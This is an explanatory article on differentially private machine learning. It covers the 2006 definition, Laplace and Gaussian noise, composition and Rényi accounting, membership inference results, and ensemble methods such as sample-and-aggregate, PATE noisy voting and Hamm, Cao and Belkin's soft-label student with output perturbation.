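# Differentially private learning with ensembles trained on separate data partitions

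## What does differential privacy promise?

Differentially private learning trains machine-learning models on personal data, such as hospital records or private messages, with a mathematical limit on what the result can reveal about any one contributor. Some methods add random noise while a single model trains. Others split the data into disjoint parts, train a separate model on each, and release only a noisy summary of the models' answers. All of them use the same definition of privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published in 2006.

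### Membership inference

A trained model can reveal whether a particular record was in its training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has the record queries the model and looks for signs that it was trained on that record. This can do harm by itself. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

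Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built the attack from "shadow" models, which imitate the target. They trained these on data they controlled, so they knew which records each had seen in training. They then trained a classifier to tell a model's outputs on its training records from its outputs on new ones. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge data, it exceeded 70%.

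How well an attacker can tell whether a text was in a language model's training data depends a lot on how often training repeats the text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run one of the strongest known attacks on models of up to a billion parameters. They measured the attack's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC stayed below 0.7 after a single pass over the data. When they trained a small model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

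Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran an official training stage of the open model OLMo 2 1B and chose by coin flip which documents to insert. They could compare the result with a twin model that had not trained on those documents, which a real attacker could not do. At a 1% false alarm rate, their main score still detected only 3.8% of the documents that appeared once, although a refined score with a separate threshold for each subject area detected 31.4%. For scientific papers, the detection rate passed 50% somewhere between four and eight appearances.

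Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller and often private dataset, leaks far more. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) identified 66.3% of the training passages of a fine-tuned GPT-2 at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best earlier attack had identified 17.5%, so a developer who relied on it would have underestimated the leak almost fourfold. On a news dataset, updating only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) cut the new attack's detection rate from 82.6% to 1.5%, but a stronger attack might detect more. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can work, including attacks not yet invented.

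### The definition of 2006

In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues placed a condition on the algorithm that produces a release, rather than on the release itself. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, meaning two that differ in one protected unit, such as one person's record. A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

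Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the limit applies in both directions. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's own random choices. The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or prior knowledge, even if the attacker knows every other record. The definition requires randomness, because a deterministic algorithm can satisfy it only if its output does not depend on the data. The 2006 paper used the name "ε-indistinguishability", and Michael Schroeder suggested the present name.

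A small epsilon means strong protection. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 at epsilon 0.1, 2.72 at 1, and 22,000 at 10. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) describes two ways to interpret this factor. First, it limits how much a contributor's record can raise the chance of a bad outcome, such as an insurer refusing her cover because of a published analysis. If that outcome has a 1% chance without her record, it has at most a 2.72% chance with it at epsilon 1. Second, it limits how much the output can help an attacker tell which of two neighbouring datasets is the real one. The output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, so at epsilon 1 an even guess can become at most 73% confidence.

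The same factor limits membership inference. An attack's detection rate is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, which follows from a result on statistical tests that Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) cite in the journal version of the 2006 paper. With an epsilon of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attack can detect at most 2.72% of members. Without such protection, Ilić and colleagues detected 66.3%.

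The mathematics does not determine epsilon, which Dwork and colleagues call "a parameter chosen by policy". *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that analysts usually keep it below 1 for simple database statistics, while deep learning practitioners commonly accept values up to 10. At 10, the cap on detections at 1% false alarms is far above 100%, so the inequality alone rules out almost nothing, even if real attacks succeed much less often than the worst case allows. The label "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of epsilon. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues), which gives a software vendor's guarantee that re-identification is impossible as an example of a claim that needs scrutiny.

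The unit of protection matters as much as epsilon. If ten hospitals pool their admissions data, record-level privacy hides whether any one admission is in the pool, but it protects a patient with twenty admissions less well. Person-level privacy hides all twenty together. Party-level privacy hides everything a hospital contributed, including whether it took part. The same epsilon is a much stronger promise for a hospital than for an admission, and it is usually harder to achieve.

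Definitions also differ in which datasets count as neighbours. The 2006 paper replaces one entry with another, which keeps the dataset's size fixed, while the journal version adds or removes an entry. A replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so a given epsilon is roughly twice as strong under the replacement rule. Comparing epsilons from two papers therefore requires checking both choices.

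### Noise in proportion to sensitivity

An analyst can meet the definition by computing the true answer and adding noise. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the answer, which is the most the answer can change between any two neighbouring datasets. A count has sensitivity 1 because one person can change it by at most 1. Sensitivity depends on the question and not on the data at hand.

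Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its density at y is (1/2λ) × e^(−|y|/λ), and they set the scale λ to the sensitivity divided by epsilon. Suppose 100 patients in a dataset have diabetes, including Alice. A hospital publishes the count with epsilon 1, so λ is also 1. Without Alice, the true count would be 99.

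A published figure of 101.3 is 1.3 above the true count if Alice is in the data and 2.3 above it if she is not. The densities are ½e^(−1.3) = 0.136 and ½e^(−2.3) = 0.050, and their ratio is e, or 2.72, which is exactly the limit. If the figure is 98, the distances are 2 and 1 and the ratio is 1/e, or 0.37. For figures between 99 and 100, the ratio is between these extremes; at 99.4 it is 0.82. The ratio is always between 0.37 and 2.72 because the two distances never differ by more than 1.

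The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 whether the hospital has two hundred patients or two million, so it usually adds little relative error to a count from a large dataset. A sum of unbounded numbers, however, has infinite sensitivity because one new record could hold any value. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the gradients used to train a neural network generally have no usable bound either. The usual remedy is to clip each contribution to a fixed maximum size before adding it up. Ensembles trained on disjoint partitions get their bound from the split, because each record can affect only one model.

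### Delta and Gaussian noise

Most work on machine learning uses a relaxed version of the guarantee with a second parameter, delta:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

People often describe this as epsilon-differential privacy "except with probability δ". Mironov objects that the same values of ε and δ can cover two very different kinds of failure. Either a somewhat larger limit occasionally replaces e^ε, or the release occasionally exposes a person completely.

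An example from Dwork and colleagues shows how bad the severe kind can be. A procedure publishes each record in full with some small probability. Removing Alice changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most that amount, yet if the dataset is large, almost every run publishes somebody's data. Pure epsilon-differential privacy excludes this procedure at any epsilon, because an output containing Alice's record has probability zero when she is absent, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The version with delta allows the procedure if delta is at least the probability of publishing a record. The standard advice is therefore to keep delta far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. With a million records and a delta of one in a million, the definition would allow an average of one record to be published in full per release.

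Delta is worth accepting because it permits Gaussian noise. Far enough into the tails, the ratio of the two densities exceeds any fixed limit, so no epsilon is enough by itself, but results that far out are rare and delta can cover their probability. This failure is mild, since the guarantee still holds for any smaller positive delta with some larger epsilon. For epsilon below 1, the classical rule sets the noise's standard deviation to √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × sensitivity / ε.

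For a single count, at an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 9.7, against 2.8 for Laplace noise. But Gaussian noise can be the smaller of the two when one person affects many numbers at once. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the changes, while Gaussian noise depends on their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. If one person can shift each of 1,000 counts by 1, the sum is 1,000 but the length is only 31.6. Each count then needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 2,800, or Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 306. Models have thousands or billions of parameters, which is why Gaussian noise is preferred in private training.

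### Many releases from the same data

Differential privacy is practical partly because post-processing cannot weaken its guarantee. Post-processing is any further computation on a differentially private output that does not use the private data again. An analyst can round a noisy count, plot it or train a model on it without further privacy loss.

Under basic composition, the epsilons of repeated releases add up, and so do the deltas, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients, each of which publishes an analysis with the same ε. A patient of both hospitals has a guarantee of 2ε, although the hospitals never coordinated. If no patient appears in both datasets, each patient keeps the guarantee of ε from one hospital.

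Plain addition is pessimistic for long sequences, because some noisy answers hint that a person is present and others that the person is absent, and the hints partly cancel. Advanced composition takes advantage of this. For k releases, each with parameters ε and δ, it gives a total epsilon of

√(2k ln(1/δ′)) × ε + kε(e^ε − 1)

and a total delta of kδ + δ′, where the analyst picks δ′. Take 1,000 counts with Laplace noise, each at epsilon 0.01. Addition gives 10. The advanced formula with δ′ = 10⁻⁵ gives 1.62. The advantage vanishes when each release is expensive: for 100 releases at epsilon 1 the formula yields about 220, and addition only 100.

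Group privacy extends the guarantee to several units at once. If two datasets differ in k records, one can be turned into the other through k single-record changes. Each change contributes a factor of e^ε to the privacy bound, so the guarantee for a group of k has an epsilon of kε. Delta can grow much faster, to as much as k × e^(kε) × δ. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues with up to 20 examples per user, a record-level guarantee with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10⁻²⁴ becomes a user-level guarantee with an epsilon of 40 and a delta of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An epsilon of 40 offers no meaningful protection, which is a strong argument for choosing the right unit at the start instead of converting afterwards.

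### Rényi differential privacy

A Gaussian release satisfies a whole curve of epsilon-delta pairs. Advanced composition forces the analyst to pick one point on the curve for each release, and every pick discards information. Mironov's alternative measures the distance between the two output distributions with the Rényi divergence. For an order r above 1, and with P and Q as the output distributions on two neighbouring datasets, it is

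D_r(P‖Q) = 1/(r − 1) × log E[(P(x)/Q(x))^r],

where E is the average over outputs x drawn from Q. An algorithm has cost c at order r if this quantity is at most c for every pair of neighbours. Pure differential privacy caps the ratio at its worst output. The Rényi version caps an average in which large ratios weigh more as r rises, and in the limit of infinite r the two conditions coincide. A finite cost still excludes the procedure that publishes random records in full, because an output that is impossible without Alice would make the average infinite.

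The accounting is simple. Costs at the same order add up, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on a quantity of sensitivity 1 costs r/(2σ²). To report the total in the usual form, the analyst converts a cost c at order r into

ε = c + log(1/δ)/(r − 1).

If an analyst releases 1,000 counts with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 100, the Rényi divergence bound at order r is r/20,000 for each count and r/20 for all of them together. With a delta of 10⁻⁵, this gives an epsilon of 11.6 at order 2, 1.57 at order 16, and 5.1 at order 100. All three are valid for the same releases, so the analyst tries many orders and reports the smallest epsilon. The classical Gaussian rule followed by advanced composition, with delta split evenly between its two terms, would give nearly 14 for the same noise, and most of that figure comes from looser accounting.

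A later, tighter conversion formula in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) lowers the figure at order 16 from 1.57 to 1.32. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of both formulas. The 2019 formula is still not the tightest possible. According to *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026), the tightest conversions also use orders between 0 and 1, and omitting those orders gives a looser result even for Gaussian noise.

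### Inferences about people outside the data

Differential privacy limits what a release reveals about its contributors. It does not establish whether they consented or restrict what the organisation holding the raw records can see. It also does not stop anyone from learning facts about a population and applying them to individuals.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a smoker. An attacker who knows that Alice smokes learns from a differentially private study that smoking and lung disease are correlated, and concludes that she is at high risk. This may harm her, for instance if the attacker is an insurer, but the attacker would have reached practically the same conclusion had she stayed out of the study. The same inference applies to smokers who never took part. Shokri and colleagues argue similarly that a machine learning model that predicts well on new people relies on correlations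 that hold for the whole population, so its maker cannot block such inferences and keep the model useful.

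## Why does splitting the data among separate models help?

To add noise in proportion to sensitivity, the analyst needs a limit on how much one record can change the result, and that limit is hard to find for a trained neural network. When each model is trained on a separate part of the data, a record can affect only one model, so the analyst no longer needs to know how much the record can change that model.

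### Sample-and-aggregate

The general method, called sample-and-aggregate, dates from 2007. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011), the full version of the original paper, motivates it with clustering. A clustering program finds a few central points that summarise a dataset. On some datasets, moving one point can shift these centres by a distance comparable to the dataset's width, so adding enough noise for the worst case would make them useless. But if the data form clear clusters, a small random sample has nearly the same centres as the full dataset. The method therefore runs the program on many small samples, picks a central value among the answers and adds noise to that value. The analyst does not need to study how the program works.

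Nissim and colleagues drew samples that could overlap, so a record could appear in several. Disjoint blocks are simpler because each record appears in only one. The estimator in *Efficient, Differentially Private Point Estimators* (2008) divides the data into k such blocks, computes an estimate on each, averages the estimates and adds Laplace noise. Suppose there are 50 blocks and the estimates always lie between 0 and 100. Changing one record changes only one estimate, by at most 100, so the average moves by at most 2. At epsilon 1, the noise needs a scale of 2. A single estimate from all the data would need a scale of 100, unless its sensitivity had a tighter bound.

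The drawback is that the noise depends on the number of blocks, not the number of people. *Unbiased Statistical Estimation and Valid Confidence Intervals Under Differential Privacy* (2021) compares the problem to privatising the mean of a dataset with k elements, where k is the number of blocks. With 50 blocks, the analyst sets the noise as if the dataset had 50 data points, even if it covers a million people. Using more blocks would reduce the noise but leave less data for each estimate.

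Classifiers output labels, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", which can't be averaged, so the models vote instead. The literature calls these hidden models teachers. Changing one record changes at most one teacher, so at most one vote moves from one label to another. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, built their method PATE on such votes. They call their privacy analysis conservative because it assumes that one changed example can alter a teacher arbitrarily. The same assumption makes the method general, because the limit of one vote holds for a decision tree, a deep network or any other learner.

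The limit depends on keeping the teachers separate. If a developer sorts patients by age and cuts the list into equal parts, adding one patient can shift others across every boundary and change many teachers. Tuning the training settings on the pooled data also lets one record influence every teacher. A person with records in several parts can change several votes.

### Why an exact vote is not private

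Splitting the data does not by itself protect privacy, because each teacher trains without any privacy protection and may memorise its part of the data. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training data outright and labels a new case by finding the most similar training example.

Hiding the teachers and publishing only the majority label is safer, but it does not give differential privacy. Suppose 101 hospitals each train a teacher to spot tumours on scans, and an attacker knows every training record but is unsure whether Alice's is included. If training is deterministic, the attacker can rebuild the 100 teachers that never had her record and train two versions of the last one, with and without her record. The attacker then looks for a scan on which the 100 teachers split 50–50 and the two versions disagree. The published majority for that scan reveals whether Alice is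 in the data.

Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017), in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, give the intuition behind voting: if 100 independently trained models all label a picture as a cat, the answer probably does not depend on any one training picture. This is reasonable for lopsided votes, but differential privacy must also cover close ones. Refusing to answer when the vote is close does not solve the problem, because one vote can then decide whether the system answers.

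### The noisy vote

Papernot and colleagues add independent Laplace noise of scale 1/g to each label's vote count and release only the label with the highest noisy count. If n_j is the number of votes for label j, the output is

the label j that maximises n_j + Laplace(1/g).

A smaller g means more noise and stronger privacy. The released label is 2g-differentially private, and the proof is short.

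Take neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any label j, and hold the noise on all the other labels fixed. On D, label j wins if its own noise exceeds some threshold T, which is the highest noisy count among its rivals minus j's true count. On D′, each rival has at most one more vote and j has at most one fewer, so the threshold is at most T + 2. The density of Laplace noise with scale 1/g falls by a factor of at most e^(2g) over a distance of 2. Therefore

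Pr[noise > T + 2] ≥ e^(−2g) × Pr[noise > T].

So j's chance of winning on D is at most e^(2g) times its chance on D′. This holds for any fixed noise on the other labels, so it also holds on average over that noise. The same argument works with D and D′ swapped. Adding up the probabilities extends the bound from single labels to sets of labels, with no delta term.

With g = 0.05, epsilon is 0.10 for one query, and changing one record multiplies any label's chance of winning by at most 1.105. Papernot and colleagues list epsilon at this setting as 0.05 per query, but their theorem gives 0.10. A larger g gives weaker privacy, although they describe a large g as giving strong privacy.

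The same noise would also protect the full list of noisy counts, with a privacy loss of 2g. One switched vote changes two counts by 1 each, so the list has a sensitivity of 2, and the ordinary Laplace rule applies. Releasing only the winner becomes an advantage under data-dependent accounting, which assigns a lower privacy loss to a query when the teachers strongly agree.

### How often the noise changes the answer

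Noise is useful only if the right label still usually wins. Let G be the vote gap, the difference in votes between the most popular label and the runner-up. The runner-up overtakes the leader only if the difference between their two noise values exceeds G. Papernot and colleagues work out the distribution of that difference. In units of the noise scale, its density at x is (1 + |x|)/(4e^|x|). Integrating from gG upwards gives the chance that the runner-up finishes ahead:

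(2 + gG) / (4 × exp(gG)).

This is an upper bound on the chance that the runner-up wins, since a third label could beat both. Adding up the same expression for every rival, using each rival's own gap, gives an upper bound on the total chance that the answer changes.

Suppose 250 teachers vote with g = 0.05, and the leader has 200 votes and the runner-up 50. The gap G is 150, so gG is 7.5, and the formula gives a probability of 9.5/(4 × 1,808), or about 0.13%, that noise puts the runner-up ahead. If eight other labels have no votes, each trails by 200 and adds about 0.014%. The noise on each count has a standard deviation of 28 votes, but the total probability that it changes the result is at most 0.24%.

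A gap of 150 is realistic for easy tasks. Papernot and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 250 teachers on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The average gap stayed above 60% of the number of teachers, which is 150 votes for an ensemble of 250. But individual images can have much smaller gaps. The formula gives 28% at a gap of 20 and 50% at a tie.

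Small ensembles do badly at this noise level. If ten teachers agree unanimously, the gap is 10, and any given rival label has a 38% chance of beating their choice. With more teachers, the same level of agreement produces a larger gap. If the ensemble doubled to 500 teachers with a gap of 60% of the votes, g could fall to 0.025 without changing the result of the error formula, which would halve the privacy loss per query.

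Doubling the number of teachers would halve each teacher's training data. On MNIST, the 250 teachers had an average accuracy of 83.86%, against 99.18% for one non-private model trained on all the data. Their noisy vote reached 93.18%, so voting recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy lost by training on small parts. Adding teachers therefore helps only until they have too little data to learn the task.

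### Soft majority voting

The vote can also be randomised without adding noise to the counts. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, use a soft majority vote between two labels, which picks each label with probability proportional to

exp(ε × votes / 2).

One switched vote changes the gap between the labels by 2, so it changes the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, and the answer is ε-differentially private. This is a case of the exponential mechanism, a general method for choosing privately among options. It scores every option and picks each with probability proportional to exp(ε × score / (2s)), where s is the sensitivity of the score. Here the score is the number of votes, and s is 1.

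With two labels, a gap of 150 and ε = 0.10, the soft vote picks the less popular label with probability 1/(1 + e^7.5), or 0.055%, compared with 0.13% for the Laplace vote at the same ε. The soft vote is at least as accurate as the Laplace vote at every gap, though the two barely differ when the vote is close. Adding Gumbel noise of scale 2/ε to each count, instead of Laplace noise, and releasing the label with the highest noisy count gives exactly the same probabilities as the soft vote.

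### Parallel composition

Disjoint data can also help through parallel composition, which is easy to confuse with sample-and-aggregate. Under this rule, if a developer trains each model on its own part of the data with differential privacy at the same epsilon, then publishing all the models together is also differentially private at that epsilon. The epsilons do not add up, because each record affects only one model.

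*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) illustrates the benefit of splitting data with a simple way to protect US census counts. The method takes noisy measurements separately in each of millions of census blocks, the smallest areas in the data. Because the blocks don't overlap, each can use the entire privacy budget without increasing the total. If every block has a budget of 1, so does the whole release.

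Parallel composition adds noise to every part, whereas sample-and-aggregate adds noise only when it combines the answers. Adding noise to every part usually reduces accuracy more. If 250 offices each publish a count with Laplace noise and an analyst adds them up, the noise in the total has a standard deviation about 16 times as large as if the analyst had added noise once to the true total. Similarly, training a model privately on 240 images is much harder than training one privately on 60,000, because each image has more influence on the result and takes more noise to conceal. With parallel composition, however, the developer can publish the models themselves, whereas teachers trained without privacy have to stay secret.

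### Models, answers or a student

A developer with an ensemble could release the models, their answers to queries, or a new model trained on those answers.

Releasing teachers trained without differential privacy gives no differential privacy at any epsilon. Abadi and colleagues suggest that most attackers may only query a model, but that some could inspect its internals, particularly if it runs on a device they control. Publishing the teachers is safe only if the developer trained each one with differential privacy.

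The developer can instead keep the teachers on a server and answer queries with noisy votes. Dwork and Feldman call this a private prediction interface. Their definition requires the whole record of queries and answers to be differentially private with respect to the training data, even if the user picks each query after seeing earlier answers. They suggest that this would be enough for most uses in medical diagnosis and note that credit bureaus already offer their models only through electronic interfaces. Restricting users to queries does not protect the training data by itself, since Shokri and colleagues used only queries in their membership inference attacks on Google's and Amazon's services.

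Private prediction loses some privacy with each answer. If each answer has an epsilon of 0.10, simple addition gives a total epsilon of 10 after 100 queries and 100 after 1,000. Tighter accounting slows this growth but does not stop it in general, so the developer must eventually add more noise or stop answering. The teachers must also stay secret for as long as the service runs.

Using a student fixes in advance the number of queries that consume privacy budget. The developer collects N auxiliary examples, which are unlabelled and usually public, and has the teachers label each one by noisy vote. The developer then trains the student on the labelled examples and releases it. The student depends on the private data only through the N noisy labels, so its training is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. If 100 labels have a total epsilon of 10 by simple addition, the student's epsilon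 is 10 however many queries it later answers, even if an attacker reads every parameter. The developer can then delete the teachers, along with anything they memorised.

A student needs suitable auxiliary data, and it can learn only from those examples and their noisy labels. Dwork and Feldman note that the guarantee covers the teachers' training data but not the auxiliary examples, which the student may memorise like any other model. If a hospital used its own patients' unlabelled scans as auxiliary data, the guarantee would not cover those scans.

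## How does the method of Hamm, Cao and Belkin work?

*Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (Hamm, Cao and Belkin, 2016) uses a student to combine knowledge from many parties that each hold private data, such as hospitals or smartphone owners. The method leaves the teachers' votes exact and adds noise only once, to the finished student. The number of auxiliary examples therefore doesn't affect the privacy loss, but the student has to be a simple model because the privacy proof requires a limit on how much changed labels can change the student.

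### Averaging the parties' models

*Multiparty Differential Privacy via Aggregation of Locally Trained Classifiers* (Pathak, Rane and Raj, 2010) describes an earlier method that combines the models directly. It is designed for parties that want a joint classifier but will not show their data to each other or to a central organiser. Each party trains a logistic regression model, which multiplies each feature of a case by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. The parties then average their weights and add Laplace noise.

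They do this with cryptography, so no party has to show its model to anyone. The organiser works only with encrypted or masked values, and the result comes out in pieces that add up to the noisy average. The protocol assumes that everyone follows the rules but may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

The method's privacy guarantee is record-level. The noise scale is 2/(n_min × ε × L), where n_min is the number of records in the smallest dataset and L is the regularisation strength, which sets how heavily training penalises large weights. The smallest dataset determines the noise because a model trained on fewer records depends more on each one. Jayaraman, Evans and colleagues (2018) showed in *Distributed Learning without Distress* that the method adds more noise than necessary. If one of M models changes, the average moves only 1/M as far, so the noise scale can be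 M times smaller.

Pathak and colleagues tested their method on US census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided 32,561 records among five parties. The averaged model did best when the parties had equal shares of about 6,500 records, and worse when the smallest party had 4,884 or 3,256. The parties wanted to avoid pooling their data, but a single private model trained on the pooled data did much better than any of these. It matched the non-private model except at small values of epsilon.

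Averaging also becomes less accurate as the number of parties, M, grows. Even without noise, the averaged weights can differ from a pooled model's weights by up to (M − 1)/(n_min × L). If the parties hold equal shares of n records, this bound is M(M − 1)/(nL), which grows roughly with the square of M. Jayaraman and colleagues think any method that aggregates finished models inevitably loses some accuracy when many parties each hold little data.

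Averaging parameters also requires models of the same form. One hospital's decision tree might split patients first by age and another's by blood pressure. Two such trees have no meaningful average, and neither do a tree and a logistic regression model. Hamm and colleagues therefore combine the models' predictions instead of their parameters.

### From local classifiers to a student

Each party trains a classifier on its own data with any learning algorithm and sends only the classifier to a trusted entity. The entity runs all M classifiers on N unlabelled auxiliary examples and records their votes. It then trains a linear student on these examples, adds random noise to the student's weights and publishes the result.

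The trusted entity sees every classifier without any protection, so the method requires more trust than the protocol of Pathak and colleagues, whose organiser never sees a model.

Hamm and colleagues also considered but rejected two simpler ways to use the collected classifiers. Publishing all of them would require far more noise, because one party's data can completely change that party's classifier and no averaging reduces the effect. Answering users' queries with noisy votes would increase the privacy loss with each answer.

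The student trains on exact votes, so the privacy proof must also cover its training and limit how far the student's weights can move when one party's data changes. If the votes were already noisy, training the student would be post-processing, and the student could be any model.

### Adding noise to a trained model

In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009), Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate derived such a limit for a family of models that includes logistic regression. Their method, output perturbation, which Hamm and colleagues used, trains a model normally and then adds noise to its weights. They also proposed adding noise to the function that training minimises, which generally gave more accurate models. A third option, as *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2019) explains, is to add noise to each update during training.

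Suppose each example has a list of features x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. Training looks for the weights w that minimise

(1/N) × Σ loss(y × w·x) + (L/2) × ‖w‖².

The first term is the average loss over the N examples. The product w·x is the student's score, and its sign is the predicted label. The second term is the regularisation penalty, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector.

Because of the penalty, the function is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Changing the training data adds another function to it. If the slope of this added function is never more than s, then the original function's slope at the new lowest point is also at most s, because the two slopes cancel there. The penalty makes the original slope grow by at least L for each unit of distance from the old lowest point, so the new lowest point is at most s/L away from the old one.

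In ordinary training on n records, changing one record changes one of the n terms in the average, which changes the average's slope by at most 2/n. The sensitivity of the weights is therefore 2/(nL).

To make the weights ε-differentially private, the developer adds a noise vector with a random direction. The vector's probability density is proportional to exp(−ε × length / S), where S is the sensitivity. The noise grows with the number of weights, d. Its average length is d × S/ε, and its standard deviation in any one direction is √(d + 1) × S/ε.

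This argument requires several conditions:

- The student is linear in its features. The features can be a complicated transformation of the raw data, but the transformation has to be fixed in advance.
- The loss is convex and has a continuous slope that is never steeper than 1.
- Every feature vector has a length of at most 1.

Hamm and colleagues also assume that the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most c. They use this assumption in their accuracy bound but not in their privacy proof. Logistic regression meets all the conditions with c = 1/4. A smoothed version of the support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, also meets them. The privacy proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum.

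None of this restricts the teachers. But Papernot and colleagues, whose method PATE builds on this work, criticise the limits on the student, which they say effectively confine the method to logistic regression. A reviewer for ICML, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked how the method could release a decision tree or a random forest. Output perturbation as used here cannot do this, because it adds noise to a list of weights and a tree is not a list of weights.

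### Why majority labels fail

The simplest way to label the auxiliary data is by majority vote. As in the earlier example of the 101 hospitals, one party decides the label when the others tie. In the worst case, the others tie on every auxiliary example. If the deciding party's data then changes so that its classifier gives the opposite answers, all N labels flip and the student learns the opposite classifier.

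This is very unlikely, but the noise must be large enough to cover it. Flipping one label changes the slope contributed by that example by at most 2/N. Flipping all N labels therefore changes the total slope by at most N × 2/N = 2, and the weights can move by up to 2/L. Ordinary training has a sensitivity of 2/(nL), which shrinks as the dataset grows. With majority labels, adding auxiliary examples does not reduce the sensitivity, because one party may cast the deciding vote on all of them. Adding parties does not reduce it either, since a deciding vote has the same effect among 101 parties as among 20,001.

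### Weighting examples by their votes

Hamm and colleagues solve this by training on the share of positive votes instead of the winning label. If a is the fraction of teachers that vote for +1, the loss on an example is

a × loss(w·x) + (1 − a) × loss(−w·x).

This amounts to including each example twice, once with each label, and weighting each copy by its share of the votes. A unanimous vote gives the same loss as a majority label. With a 51–50 vote, the positive copy has a weight of 0.505 and the negative copy 0.495. If one teacher switches from positive to negative, these weights swap, which barely affects the student, whereas a majority label would flip.

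One party can change *a* by at most 1/M on each example. The slope of the training function therefore changes by at most 2/M in total, even if the party switches its vote on every example, and the sensitivity of the weights falls from 2/L to 2/(LM). The proof allows any change to one party's classifier, so the guarantee is party-level.

Training on vote shares, which Hamm and colleagues call soft labels, requires far less noise in practice than training on majority labels. Their biggest tests used 20,000 parties and L = 0.0001. The sensitivity is then 2/0.0001 = 20,000 with majority labels and 2/(0.0001 × 20,000) = 1 with soft labels. For a student with 50 weights at epsilon 1, the noise vector has an average length of a million with majority labels and 50 with soft labels. Its standard deviation in any one direction is about 143,000 and about 7, respectively.

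The effect of this noise depends on how large the student's own weights are. With logistic loss, a student whose weights are all zero has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and no penalty. The best student's loss and penalty together can't exceed that, so its penalty, (L/2) × ‖w‖², is at most 0.69. At L = 0.0001, its weights have a length of at most 118, so no example can have a score above 118. Noise of 143,000 therefore makes the predictions random, while noise of 7 can leave many of them unchanged.

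For logistic regression, the same limit means that two students can be at most about 235 apart, so the sensitivity of 20,000 is a large overestimate. But majority labels would remain useless even with a sensitivity of 235. At an epsilon of 10, which is already weak protection, the noise in one direction would have a standard deviation of 168, more than the highest possible score.

Soft labels change what the student learns. Hamm and colleagues show that as the number of parties grows, training on soft labels becomes equivalent to training on labels from a randomly chosen teacher. They treat the vote share as an estimate of the probability that the true label is positive, but an ICML reviewer asked how the two are related. The two can differ a lot. Suppose 60% of scans with a certain appearance show a tumour, and every teacher learns this correctly. All of them will predict "tumour" for such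 a scan, so the vote share, which measures how much the teachers agree, will be 100% rather than 60%.

### What the error bound guarantees

Hamm and colleagues also bound the student's expected loss on new examples. With high probability, it exceeds the loss of any chosen reference classifier w₀ by at most the sum of three terms:

- 4d²(c + L) × log²(d/δ₁) / (L²M²ε²), for the privacy noise
- 16 × (32 + log(1/δ₂)) / (LN), for the limited number of auxiliary examples
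- (L/2) × ‖w₀‖², for the regularisation penalty

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the chances that the noise or the sample of auxiliary examples is unusually bad. They are unrelated to the δ of differential privacy.

The first term is O(1/(ε²M²)), so doubling either the number of parties or epsilon cuts it to a quarter. The term is squared because the typical length of the noise is proportional to 1/(Mε), and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of the distance from that minimum. For majority labels, the corresponding term is O(1/ε²), which does not shrink as more parties join. The second term is O(1/N), so it halves when the number of auxiliary examples doubles. The third does not depend on the amount of data. Stronger regularisation shrinks the first two terms but raises the third, because it keeps the student from using large weights.

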